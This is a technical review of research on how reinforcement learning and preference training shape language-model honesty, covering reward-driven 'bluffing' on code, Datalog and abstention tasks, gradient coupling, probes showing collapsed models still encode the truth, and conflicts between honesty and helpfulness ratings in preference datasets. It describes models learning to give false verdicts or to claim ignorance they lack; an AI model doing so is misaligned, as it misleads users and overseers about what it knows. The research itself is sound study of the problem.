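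Tests can expose a bug but cannot prove that there is none, so every "correct" verdict earns a fixed reward $b$ without being checked. A "buggy" verdict earns $r$ if the counterexample works and nothing otherwise. A model can therefore avoid the risk of earning nothing by calling a buggy program correct.

In the Datalog task, the model gets some facts, a set of if-then rules over 20 symbols, and a goal, and must decide whether the goal follows from the facts and rules. "Derivable" earns 1 with a valid proof and $b$ without one. "Underivable" earns $r$ if the model correctly lists everything that does follow, and 0 if the list is wrong. Each underivable instance is a copy of a derivable one with a single symbol changed, so the model can't use length to tell them apart. A program could check both verdicts, but Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately reward unproved claims to imitate the code task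 with instances they can generate and grade exactly.

The abstention task uses grade-school math problems. A right number scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong number scores $-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged and gives the same structure as before, with $b = \lambda$ for abstaining and $r = 1 + \lambda$ for a right answer. The risk in this task is that the model says "I don't know" when it does know the answer.

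The mathematics model had 1.5 billion parameters and the Datalog models had 3 billion. The two code models were Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 billion, and Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion. One Datalog model trained on proofs two levels deep and the other on proofs three levels deep. Before reinforcement learning, the share of successful attempts, $p$, was between 0.66 and 0.77 in all three tasks.

Bottman and Oblomkov define honesty as the share of buggy programs, or underivable instances, on which the model gives the true verdict. On its own, this measures truthfulness rather than honesty, since a model that sincerely mistook buggy programs for correct ones would also score badly.

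### One group of eight answers

Suppose $b$ is 0.6 and $r$ is 1, and the model writes eight answers about one buggy program. Four are bluffs, which earn 0.6 each. The other four are attempts, three of which succeed and earn 1 each, while one fails and earns 0. The average reward is 5.4/8 = 0.675. GRPO subtracts this average from each answer's reward, so each bluff gets −0.075, each successful attempt +0.325 and the failed attempt −0.675. The attempts total +0.30 and the bluffs −0.30, so the model becomes more likely to call the program buggy.

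If $r$ is only 0.7, the average falls to 0.5625. Each successful attempt still scores 0.1375 above it, but the failed one scores 0.5625 below it. These differences now sum to −0.15 across the attempts, so the model learns to bluff.

In general, if $k$ of $n$ answers are bluffs, the expected scores are

$$\text{bluff: } \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad \text{attempt: } \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

so every mixed group favours the attempt when $pr > b$ and the bluff when $pr < b$. The covariance theorem gives the same answer for a single prompt, since $pr - b$ is the gap in mean reward between the two verdicts.

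Bottman and Oblomkov tested this comparison in seven combinations of task and model. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as at most 20% honesty. Most runs below 1 collapsed, usually to almost no honest verdicts. The threshold of 1 applies to GRPO without the common step of dividing scores by their spread. They calculate that this division would move the threshold on one Datalog model to about 0.77, but they did not train with it.

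The abstention runs also show how a policy learned on some questions spreads to others. Before training, the mathematics model answered correctly 70% of the time. By the break-even rule in Kalai and colleagues' grading argument, answering and abstaining would therefore earn the same average score with a penalty of 2.34 points per error. When the penalty was four times as large, the model learned to abstain on at least 99% of new problems. It abstained even on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, although answering those would have earned more points.

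### How correct programs affect verdicts on buggy ones

The comparison of $pr$ with $b$ leaves out the correct programs, for which "correct" is the right answer. Rewarding that answer on a correct program can also make the model more likely to call a buggy program correct.

Write $h_i$ for the model's chance of calling program $i$ buggy. The log-odds of that verdict are $x_i = \log h_i - \log(1-h_i)$. The models state their verdict first. The derivative of $\log h_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is $1-h_i$, and that of $\log(1-h_i)$ is $-h_i$, so whichever verdict an answer gives, the verdict's part of its gradient lies along $\nabla x_i$. Weighting each answer by its score and adding up the group gives $P_i \nabla x_i$, where $P_i$ is the total score of the "buggy" answers. In the worked group with $r = 1$, $P_i$ is 0.30. Averaged over random groups of $n$ answers,

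$$\mathbb{E}[P_i] = (n-1)\,h_i(1-h_i)\,\times\,(\text{mean reward for "buggy"} - \text{mean reward for "correct"})$$

On a buggy program, the difference in brackets is $p_i r - b$, where $p_i$ is the success rate of attempts on that program. On a correct program it is $-b$, because no counterexample can work. The factor $h_i(1-h_i)$ is largest when the model's answers are evenly split and zero when they all agree.

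A training step of size $\eta$ then changes the log-odds on any program $j$ by approximately

$$\Delta x_j \approx \eta \sum_i P_i \,\bigl(\nabla x_i \cdot \nabla x_j\bigr)$$

so each inner product measures how far an update on program $i$ moves the verdict on program $j$. Bottman and Oblomkov simplify this sum by replacing the individual inner products with averages: $K$ for two buggy programs, and $sK$ for one buggy and one correct program. The ratio $s$ is the coupling. It is 0 if updates on correct programs leave the verdicts on buggy ones alone, and 1 if they move those verdicts as much as updates on buggy programs do.

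With these averages, honesty on a buggy program outside the batch is expected to rise exactly when

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_{\text{cor}}\;c}{W_{\text{bug}}\;b}$$

$W_{\text{bug}}$ and $W_{\text{cor}}$ are the sums of $h_i(1-h_i)$ over the buggy and the correct programs, respectively, so they measure how many of each are still undecided. The weighted success rate $\tilde{p}$ averages $p_i$ over the buggy programs, with more weight on undecided ones. The payoff gap $c$ is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a correct program. In the code task $c$ equals $b$, and in Datalog it is about 1, because most derivable instances earn the full reward for a proof. The term $\kappa$ is therefore the extra margin honest attempts need to outweigh the pull of the correct programs.

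The effect appears when the worked example includes a second group of eight answers, about a correct program. Four say "correct" and receive a reward of 0.6, and four say "buggy" and receive 0. The average reward is 0.3, so the scores of the "buggy" answers total −1.2. If $s$ is 1, the combined push on the buggy program is 0.30 − 1.2 = −0.9, and the model learns to bluff even though attempts receive more reward than bluffs. Here $\kappa$ is 1, so $\tilde{p}r/b$ would have to exceed 2 for the push to be positive, but it is only 1.25. Raising $r$ to 1.6 would balance the two groups exactly. If all eight answers called the correct program correct, their scores would be 0 and the push would stay at +0.30.

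### A coupling close to 1

To measure $s$, Bottman and Oblomkov split the buggy programs into random halves and averaged the gradient of the log-odds over each half and over the correct programs. They then divided the inner product between the average gradients for buggy and correct programs by the inner product between those for the two buggy halves. For Datalog, they used underivable instances instead of buggy programs.

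The coupling was 1.03 on the Datalog model for two-level proofs, 0.98 on the Datalog model for three-level proofs, 0.89 on Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.99 on Phi. One update therefore moves all the verdicts in almost the same way, as if it adjusted a single bias towards one of the two words.

In the code models, the average gradients of the log-odds of "buggy" pointed in nearly the same direction for buggy and correct programs, with a squared cosine of 0.91 to 0.95 (a cosine of at least 0.95). When the reward pushes buggy programs towards "buggy" and correct ones towards "correct", the two updates therefore point in nearly opposite directions.

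Yet the two aims are compatible. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Coder already correctly identified 66% of buggy programs and 80% of correct ones, and a better model could in principle identify all of both. The updates conflict because shifting the model's general bias toward calling programs buggy or correct is easier than improving its judgement of individual programs.

### The early dip and the ceiling

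The coupling explains why honesty can fall at the start of training even when attempts earn more reward than bluffs. On the Datalog model for two-level proofs, $1 + \kappa$ started at about 3.7, higher than any reward ratio in the experiment. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. It recovered because almost all the model's answers on the derivable instances soon agreed, so those instances stopped driving updates and $\kappa$ fell.

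The dip was much deeper on code. This table shows both code models' verdicts, as percentages, on 337 buggy and 337 correct programs that they had not trained on. The runs lasted 100 steps, except Phi at 1.25, which ran for 200.

| Payoff ratio $pr/b$ | Coder: buggy called buggy | Coder: correct called correct | Phi: buggy called buggy | Phi: correct called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
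| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
| 2 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

At 1.25, the coder's honesty fell to 0% by step 30 and was still recovering when training ended. Bottman and Oblomkov then repeated this run with the correct programs removed from the training data, which sets $\kappa$ to zero. The dip disappeared. After 10 steps the coder called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% in the original run, and after 20 steps it called all of them buggy. But training no longer rewarded the coder for calling correct programs correct, and by step 30 it called all of those buggy too. This was a single run, but the effect is large and the equations predict both results.

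The same spillover limits how generously a developer can reward honest verdicts. Calling a correct program buggy is false, and a large enough $r$ on buggy programs pushes the model towards saying it everywhere. Correct programs start to lose out when

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \frac{W_{\text{cor}}\;c}{s'\,W_{\text{bug}}\;b}$$

where $s'$ is the coupling in the other direction, from buggy programs to correct ones. The measured couplings put this ceiling at a payoff ratio of about 2.2 for both code models. At a ratio of 2, both still recognised correct programs about as well as before training. At 3, they called only 45% and 52% of them correct. With one run per model at each ratio, these results fit the predicted ceiling but do not locate it precisely.

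Each model's overall accuracy is the average of its two verdict columns. At ratios between 1.25 and 3, accuracy stayed at 68–77% for the coder and 69–72% for Phi, close to the values before training. The payoff mainly affected which kind of error the models made.

### When a checker lets honesty recover

The success rate $p$ also changes during training. A checker rewards only attempts that work, so the model gets better at them. Slightly below the threshold, honesty therefore depends on whether attempts improve enough to receive more reward than bluffs before bluffs replace them, which is the race in the paper's title.

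To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave honest verdicts a reward of $r$ at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. Both rewards initially had the same expected value, but writing better certificates did not increase the expected reward from the lottery. At a ratio of 0.95 on two-level Datalog, honesty fell under both rewards. It recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps in all four runs with the checker, but ended at 1% or less in all four with the lottery. Under the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the current ratio to about 1.06.

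The checker can prevent collapse only when the ratio is close to the threshold. Every run from this model at a ratio of 0.80 or lower collapsed, with or without a checker. Before the runs on three-level proofs at a ratio of 0.92 finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction that each run with the checker would have a 4–13% chance of ending at least 60% honest, and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker reached 60%, and all three lottery runs collapsed.

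These results suggested a schedule called "generous, then cut". The developer first trains under a checker with a high $r$, until the model writes better certificates and has settled its verdicts on the other items. The developer then lowers $r$ while keeping the improved success rate times $r$ above $b$.

On three-level Datalog, the first phase rewarded only valid certificates and raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. Bottman and Oblomkov then lowered the reward to a level at which the original model's ratio would have been 0.92 and the improved model's was 1.07. In three runs, honesty stayed at or above 67% and ended at 78–82%. In models trained at the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. The order of rewards therefore affected the result even though the final reward was the same. The schedule requires a checker for the honest answer, which most questions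 people ask a chatbot lack.

### Do the collapsed models still know the truth?

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether the collapsed models had lost the ability to distinguish derivable from underivable instances, or still had it but did not use it in their answers. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to the two-level Datalog model before reinforcement learning, where it separated the two kinds of instance with 99% accuracy. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten collapsed models trained from that model.

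The probe still scored a randomly chosen derivable instance higher than a randomly chosen underivable one 92–99% of the time. The models still represented the distinction internally but their answers no longer reflected it, which is the best evidence that the collapse is dishonesty rather than ignorance.

However, the scores had shifted, so with its original cutoff the probe classified 55–98% of underivable instances as derivable, in line with the models' false answers. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, just before the model gives its verdict, so it may partly reflect the upcoming answer as well as what the model represents as true. A probe can also show only that information is present, not that it functions as a belief. All the probe results come from Datalog, so they do not rule out that the collapsed code models had partly lost the ability to recognise bugs.

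### From verdicts to honesty and helpfulness

These experiments establish that, because of shared parameters, rewarding a model on one set of questions can change its honesty on another. The direction of the change depends on the payoff. The same code model, starting with the same coupling, ended up calling either 0% or 93% of buggy programs buggy, depending on $r$. This result supports the view that interference depends on how developers build the reward and the dataset, at least where one model can satisfy both aims.

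This setup is far removed from honesty and helpfulness in a chatbot. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval, and there is no user to help. Every item also shares the same two verdicts, which probably makes the coupling unusually high. A chatbot would use different words to agree that a holiday plan sounds lovely than to agree that humans use ten per cent of their brains, and nobody knows how strongly training links the two.

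The theory also replaces thousands of inner products with a few averages. This is safe only if the programs with the strongest influence on training are not also the ones most closely linked to others. Finally, the models are small, and each code result comes from one run. Near the threshold, Datalog runs that differed only in data order had very different results.

### Limits of gradient measurements

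A gradient describes only the next small step of training. On two-level Datalog, the initial gradients predicted that honesty would fall at every payoff ratio, because all the ratios were below 3.7. Yet every checked run with a ratio above 1 ended at least 94% honest. To predict the outcome, Bottman and Oblomkov also had to model how $\kappa$ and the success rate would change.

The optimiser also matters, because a conflict between two raw gradients need not appear in the update. These experiments used Adam, which rescales each weight's step and averages the current gradient with earlier ones. Rescaling hardly changed the coupling (from 0.89 to 0.84 on Qwen2.5-Coder, and by 0.01 or less on the other models). Averaging prolonged the early pull towards bluffing and delayed the predicted recovery by 4 to 9 steps. In simulations reported in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026),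 the optimiser's actual step was more likely to improve every task at once when the model had more trainable parameters.

A single figure for the whole network can also hide conflict in parts of it. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) computes a separate cosine between safety and utility gradients for each attention head, one of the parallel units within a layer. Averaging over pairs of objectives can hide conflict too. *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) points out that an average inner product near zero can mean that the gradients are unrelated or short, or that large positive and negative values cancel.

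Gradient differences caused by the data can be mistaken for differences between objectives. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) studied models that predict several properties of molecules. When two tasks shared fewer than 30% of the molecules, the gradients no longer significantly indicated how the tasks were related. If honesty examples come from trivia questions and helpfulness examples from requests for code, the cosine between their gradients may mostly reflect the difference between trivia and code.

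Batch noise shrinks the cosine between two gradients towards zero. Suppose each example's gradient is a common signal of length 1 plus random noise of length 10. Averaging eight examples reduces the noise to about 3.5. In a space with millions of dimensions, two random directions are nearly orthogonal, so the noise lengthens both averages but adds almost nothing to their inner product. Two batches from the same dataset would then have a cosine of only about 0.07, even though they share an objective. With 1,000 examples per batch, the cosine would be 0.91.

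Real gradients can be this noisy or much less so. In *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026), gradients averaged over 200 examples from image-and-text tasks had a mean cosine of 0.85 with gradients averaged over 1,000. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared gradients with the direction in weight space that would undo a model's alignment training. Across all the weights, the cosines were about 0.006 even where there were significant correlations. They were larger when computed over only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most, for example 0.12 instead of 0.03 in part of one layer.

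The coupling avoids much of this problem because it is a ratio of two inner products and does not use the noisy lengths. It can be close to 1 no matter how small both cosines are.

Even an accurate measurement of gradient conflict may be a poor predictor of the finished model's performance. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding--Generation Trade-off?*, trained small networks to answer questions about coloured grids and to generate the grids from descriptions. Across 63 configurations, conflict early in training had a rank correlation of only −0.20 with the final score, and the confidence interval included zero. Removing more and more of the conflicting part of one gradient did not change the final trade-off. These were toy tasks that ran on a laptop, but the result agrees with the earlier findings that counts of conflicting gradients do not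 track final performance well.

### Published cosines for honesty and helpfulness

Few researchers have published the cosine similarity between the gradients of an honesty loss and a helpfulness loss. Kim and Lee report the clearest example, a cosine of +0.61 on UltraFeedback. Most pairs in that dataset have the same preferred answer on both the honesty and helpfulness ratings, so much of the agreement between the gradients probably comes from the labels.

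Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, using instruction following in place of helpfulness. They used DPO on UltraFeedback to train an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on honesty and instruction following, one after the other, in both orders. During the second stage, they compared the current gradient with the gradient of the earlier objective. The average cosine similarity was +0.004 when honesty came second and −0.001 when instruction following came second.

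The models' behaviour suggests that the objectives are related, although these values suggest that they are not. Bhandari and colleagues measured the percentage of held-out pairs on which training had moved the model towards the preferred answer, where 50% means no effect. Training on honesty alone gave 85.8% on the instruction-following pairs, slightly more than the 85.1% from training on instruction following. The second training stage then improved both objectives, whichever objective was trained first.

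In a separate experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness, the cosines were also close to zero (−0.004 and −0.007), but training on the second objective reduced the model's margin on the first by 24% in one training order and 69% in the other. Near-zero cosines therefore occurred both with almost complete transfer and with a substantial loss of margin.

Bhandari and colleagues take the near-zero cosines as evidence against direct opposition between the objectives, though they call this evidence merely suggestive because it covers only the adapter's weights. Noise could also explain the near-zero values. On UltraFeedback, each current gradient came from at most eight preference pairs, and each average covers five to eight readings. The paper does not report the cosine between two batches of the same objective. If that cosine were also about 0.004, the coupling would be close to 1 and the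 strong transfer would be unsurprising.

DPO may hide some conflict between objectives. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) note in *MGDA-Decoupled* that DPO's pull towards the starting model affects every objective and can make their gradients look more alike, especially when $\beta$ is large. They add that UltraFeedback's objectives share the same prompts and answers, which may also reduce conflict.

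*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) reports angles of 79° to 84° between helpfulness and honesty. These are angles between directions in a model's activations, not between the gradients of two losses.

None of these figures compares honesty with human approval. UltraFeedback's honesty ratings are GPT-4's judgements of answers and do not test whether the model believes what it says. Its helpfulness ratings do not come from users. No one appears to have published the cosine similarity between the gradients of a reward learned from human approval and a loss that penalises a model for contradicting its own beliefs.

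## How often honesty and helpfulness ratings disagree in preference data

Researchers have counted how often ratings for different objectives disagree in UltraFeedback and similar datasets. Their results range from a small subset to more than half of all pairs, mostly because they counted different things.

### How one set of answers yields several preference pairs

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including chat prompts, standard language tasks and all the questions in TruthfulQA. For each prompt, they took one answer from each of four models, picked at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from Pythia-12B to GPT-4. To vary the answers further, they gave each model a short principle to follow, such as being honest or helpful.

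GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- Instruction following means keeping to what the prompt requires.
- Helpfulness means giving a useful and correct answer.
- Truthfulness means staying consistent with the prompt, with real-world knowledge and with the rest of the answer.
- Honesty means knowing what one does and doesn't know, and expressing uncertainty to match.

GPT-4 scored all four answers to a prompt together, following a written description of each score, and explained every score. In a separate step, it read each answer alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

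DPO uses pairs of responses rather than scores, so researchers convert the scores into pairs. Suppose a user asks how many people lived in a certain village in 1850, and none of the four models can give the correct figure. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| A: a guess stated as fact, with some local history | 5 | 2 |
| B: a rough range, marked as uncertain | 3 | 5 |
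| C: "I don't know", with advice on finding the census | 3 | 4 |
| D: a different guess, in one line | 1 | 1 |

A is rated more helpful than B and C but less honest than either. D is rated lowest on both measures, and B and C tie on helpfulness. Two of the six possible pairs therefore conflict, which is 33%, or 40% without the tied pair. A researcher who instead pairs the best answer with the worst on each rating gets A over D for helpfulness and B over D for honesty, and finds no conflict.

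### A small subset or widespread conflict?

*Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) finds that truthfulness and helpfulness agree on most samples and conflict on a small subset. The abstract gives no percentage for that subset. The paper introduces CAMP, a training method that models when the two conflict and adjusts the strength of training accordingly.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, report widespread conflicts between objectives in preference data. They count a pair of answers as conflicting if each answer is better on at least one objective. In HelpSteer, which scores answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, 11.9% of pairs conflicted when three of these objectives were included, 15.9% with four and 17.9% with all five. In BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions,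 the more helpful answer was the less harmless one in 53.8% of pairs. Neither dataset rates honesty, and the nearest substitute is HelpSteer's correctness score.

The share of answer pairs on which any of several objectives disagree is higher than the average share for two objectives. When three objectives disagree about which of two answers is better, they split two against one, so two of the three comparisons between objectives show a disagreement. The 11.9% therefore means that two HelpSteer objectives disagree on 7.9% of answer pairs on average. By the same reasoning, the average for two objectives is between 7.2% and 10.8% when all five are included.

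The BeaverTails figure has a different explanation. When a user asks for help with something dangerous, a detailed answer is often both more useful and more harmful. Most questions do not create a similar conflict between honesty and helpfulness.

The two papers do not contradict each other, because they compare different objectives and a conflict rate of 8% or 18% fits either description. The most direct figure for honesty and helpfulness is still the 18% that Tsoi and Dönmez found in UltraFeedback.

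In *Beyond Single*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found conflict in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples, but they compared the rating for a single aspect with the overall score. They note that the ratings for each aspect, taken individually, show no severe conflict. GPT-4 gave the overall score in a separate step, reading one answer at a time, so some of the 30% may come from the change in procedure.

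Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Consistency*, examined HelpSteer2, a later dataset for training helpfulness. In 40% of its pairs, the preferred answer was no more harmless than the rejected one. That figure seems to include ties, which are not conflicts.

| Count | Dataset | What has to disagree | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoi and Dönmez | UltraFeedback | Helpfulness and honesty, ties excluded | 18% |
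| Zhang and colleagues | UltraFeedback | One aspect and the overall score | Nearly 30% |
| Li and colleagues | HelpSteer | Any two of three to five objectives | 12–18% |
| Li and colleagues | BeaverTails | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 54% |
| Xu and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | Preferred answer no better on harmlessness | 40% |

### What a model learns from a conflicting pair

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that the two DPO losses on a conflicting pair are exact opposites, so training on both prevents the model from learning either objective well. In fact, only the gradients are opposite, and only at the start of training. Let $u$ be the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, with the more helpful answer as $a$ and the more honest one as $b$. The helpfulness loss is then $-\log\sigma(u)$ and the honesty loss is $-\log\sigma(-u)$. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and honesty has weight $1-w$,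 the derivative of the combined loss is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{du} = \sigma(u) - w$$

When the two objectives prefer different answers, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(u) = w$, so training settles on a compromise between those answers. With equal weights, this minimum is at $u = 0$, so training on the pair barely changes the model's relative preference from where it started. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, training makes the helpful answer relatively more likely until $u$ reaches 1.39. When both objectives prefer the same answer, the loss keeps falling as $u$ grows.

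To test the effect on training, Li and colleagues drew subsets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They used correctness and verbosity from HelpSteer, and helpfulness and harmlessness from BeaverTails. One of their two methods trained a separate copy of Alpaca-7B for each objective and averaged the weights. The more pairs conflicted, the worse the resulting models scored on both objectives. At 90%, the averaged models were hardly better than the model before training. The two copies had trained on almost opposite labels, so averaging probably cancelled most of what each had learned.

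Low-conflict data also had a drawback, because changing the weighting between the objectives made less difference to the model. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because the data had become less varied. Another, simpler reason is that if no pairs conflict, the two objectives have identical labels, so the two copies of the model train on the same data.

One remedy is for the model to write new answers, critique and revise them, and keep one only if the model's own learned rewards rank it above both original answers on both objectives. This produced 369 new answers from 582 conflicting HelpSteer pairs and 2,102 from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails pairs.

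The new answers received mixed scores from separate reward models. On HelpSteer, they scored on average 6% higher for correctness and 27% higher for verbosity than the better original answers. On BeaverTails, harmlessness scores rose but helpfulness scores fell slightly.

Many of the HelpSteer conflicts therefore came from the particular pair of answers being compared, and a better answer removed them. A better answer could also remove conflicts involving honesty, although Li and colleagues did not test this. For the village question, an answer that gave a rough range, marked it as uncertain and added the local history would probably beat both A and B.

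### Training only on pairs that agree

A simpler remedy is to drop the conflicting pairs. Xu and colleagues call a pair reward-consistent if the preferred answer earns a higher reward than the rejected one on every objective. Their argument for using such pairs concerns training methods that add a second objective to the DPO loss as a margin. Simplified, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(u - m)$, where $u$ now compares the preferred answer with the rejected one. The margin $m$ is positive if the second objective also favours the preferred answer and negative if it favours the rejected one.

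The margin changes the gradient's length but not its direction. The length is proportional to $\sigma(m - u)$, which at $u = 0$ is 0.5 without a margin, 0.73 with a margin of 1 and 0.27 with a margin of −1. The second objective therefore adds to the original gradient when the pair is reward-consistent and subtracts from it when it is not. Xu and colleagues prove that the inner product of the original gradient and the added part is non-negative exactly when the pair is reward-consistent.

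This proof covers a pair's effect on its own two answers, but not the spillover to other prompts that Bottman and Oblomkov measured.

Xu and colleagues tested the criterion by taking a model already trained to be harmless and training it for helpfulness on three versions of the same data.

| Helpfulness data used | Harmless answers (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4 | 35.9 |
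| All pairs | 56.5 | 72.3 |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1 | 74.1 |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0 | 43.4 |

Training on only the consistent pairs preserved harmlessness, but mainly by giving up most of the gain in helpfulness. The helpfulness win rate rose by 7 points, compared with 36 points for the full dataset. Xu and colleagues attribute the small gain to lost information, so they generate new answers and choose consistent pairs from them with a large gap in helpfulness. In the published version, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (2026), this raised harmlessness and helpfulness by an average of 23% over the original dataset. These figures all concern harmlessness, which conflicts with helpfulness more often than honesty does.

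Zhang and colleagues applied a similar idea to UltraFeedback, which rates answers on four aspects, including honesty and truthfulness. They paired the answer that had the highest average score with another chosen at random, and labelled each pair by one randomly chosen aspect. Small reward models then predicted the preferences on the other three aspects. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on the 30% of pairs with the strongest agreement.

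The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers, when about 30% of the labels conflicted with the overall score.

| Training data | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.0 |
| All pairs | 16.4 |
| Random 30% | 18.8 |
| All pairs, relabelled by overall score | 20.0 |
| All pairs, relabelled by average of the four aspects | 22.2 |
| 30% with most agreement | 24.7 |
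| 30% with least agreement | 12.5 |

Training on the pairs with the least agreement made the model worse than no preference training. But removing conflict can't fully explain the gain from selection. When Zhang and colleagues built the dataset so that only 10% of labels conflicted, the selected pairs still beat the full set, 26.1% to 21.1%. Pairs on which all aspects strongly agree probably also differ most in quality, which makes their labels more reliable.

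Zhang and colleagues measured only win rates, not truthfulness. Selecting for consensus could even be a poor way to teach honesty. In the village example, it would discard the pairs in which one response admits ignorance and the other offers an impressive guess. Those pairs could teach a model to admit ignorance when a guess would look more helpful.

### An early finding that preference training reduced truthfulness

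In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested the effect of training on general preference data without separating the objectives. They trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to imitate the preferred answers, then applied either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains against a reward model.

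Accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% across the models and both methods. This is probably a relative drop, since truthfulness "slightly decreases" according to a figure caption in the same paper. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the drop. That stage never compares the preferred answer with the rejected one, so conflicting labels within pairs cannot directly explain that part. The models may have learned errors from the preferred answers, or become worse at multiple-choice questions after training on conversations.

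The same models also agreed with stereotypes about social groups more often, with the rate rising from below 40% to above 80%. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest sycophancy as the cause. However, the models also improved at saying that immoral actions were immoral, on a test where the right answer was always yes. A model that had become more inclined to say yes would show both changes.

To trace the changes to individual training examples, they used influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a test example $z'$ would change if a training example $z$ counted for slightly more:

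$$I(z, z') = -\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If $I$ is negative, giving $z$ more weight would lower the loss on $z'$. Like the measures of gradient conflict, $I$ is an inner product of two gradients, but $H^{-1}$ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

For a model with billions of weights, $H$ is too large to compute, so Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju approximated it separately for each layer. To limit the error, they first converted the fine-tuned weights into a smaller, adapter-like form. They used a different loss for each training stage. For PPO, they traced influence on the reward model, because the language model does not train on the pairs directly.

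The test examples were what the model wrote before and after a training stage, so a high score marks a training example whose gradient points towards the change the researchers observed. They then picked some dataset examples that looked harmful, and the scores mostly matched their intuition.

This check is weak evidence of causation. The decisive test would be to remove the high-scoring examples, retrain the model and see whether truthfulness recovered, but the researchers used influence functions to avoid retraining. The theory behind the method also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a convex loss, which is not true of neural networks.

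The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers small models from 2023 and a dataset from 2022. Later work does not suggest that preference training must reduce truthfulness. CAMP consistently improved truthfulness in experiments on UltraFeedback and on hallucination benchmarks. Cui and colleagues had already reported that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on TruthfulQA questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. However, UltraFeedback contains TruthfulQA's questions, so the model may have trained on the test questions. Any study that trains on UltraFeedback and tests on TruthfulQA needs to remove these questions from the training data first.

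### What the ratings can hide

GPT-4 gave all of UltraFeedback's ratings, and a single judge's general impression of an answer can affect all of its scores, making them agree artificially. As a rough illustration, suppose that the true differences in helpfulness and honesty between two answers are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. The more helpful answer would then be the less honest one in 33% of pairs. Now suppose that the judge adds the same general impression to both ratings, and that the difference in this impression between the two answers has twice the variance of each true difference. The correlation rises to 0.83, and the ratings disagree in only 19% of pairs, close to the 18% in UltraFeedback.

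Random errors have the opposite effect. If the judge instead adds independent noise to each rating, with the same variance as the true differences, disagreement rises from 33% to 42%. GPT-4's ratings probably contain both kinds of error. Cui and colleagues asked three people to compare 400 pairs of answers, and GPT-4 agreed with each person about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The people agreed with one another slightly less often (55–58%). They were comparing overall quality, so these figures do not measure how reliable the honesty ratings are.

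The ratings also agree partly because of how they are defined. Cui and colleagues define a helpful answer as useful and correct, so a false answer should lose points for both helpfulness and truthfulness. A dataset that defined helpfulness as user satisfaction could show more conflict on the same answers.

More fundamentally, GPT-4 sees only the text of an answer, not what the model that wrote it knows. "The village had 1,200 inhabitants" is honest if the model knows the figure but not if it is guessing, and GPT-4 can't tell which from the sentence alone. Cui and colleagues assessed honesty using TruthfulQA and the standard language tasks because these come with reference answers. A judge can use a reference answer to check whether a confident answer is correct, but a lucky guess would still pass.

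Training on these labels adds another mismatch, because the model being trained usually did not write the answers. If a weak model honestly said "I don't know" and GPT-4 rewarded that answer, a stronger model trained on the pair may learn to deny knowledge it has. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) therefore bases its labels mainly on the model itself rather than on outside feedback.

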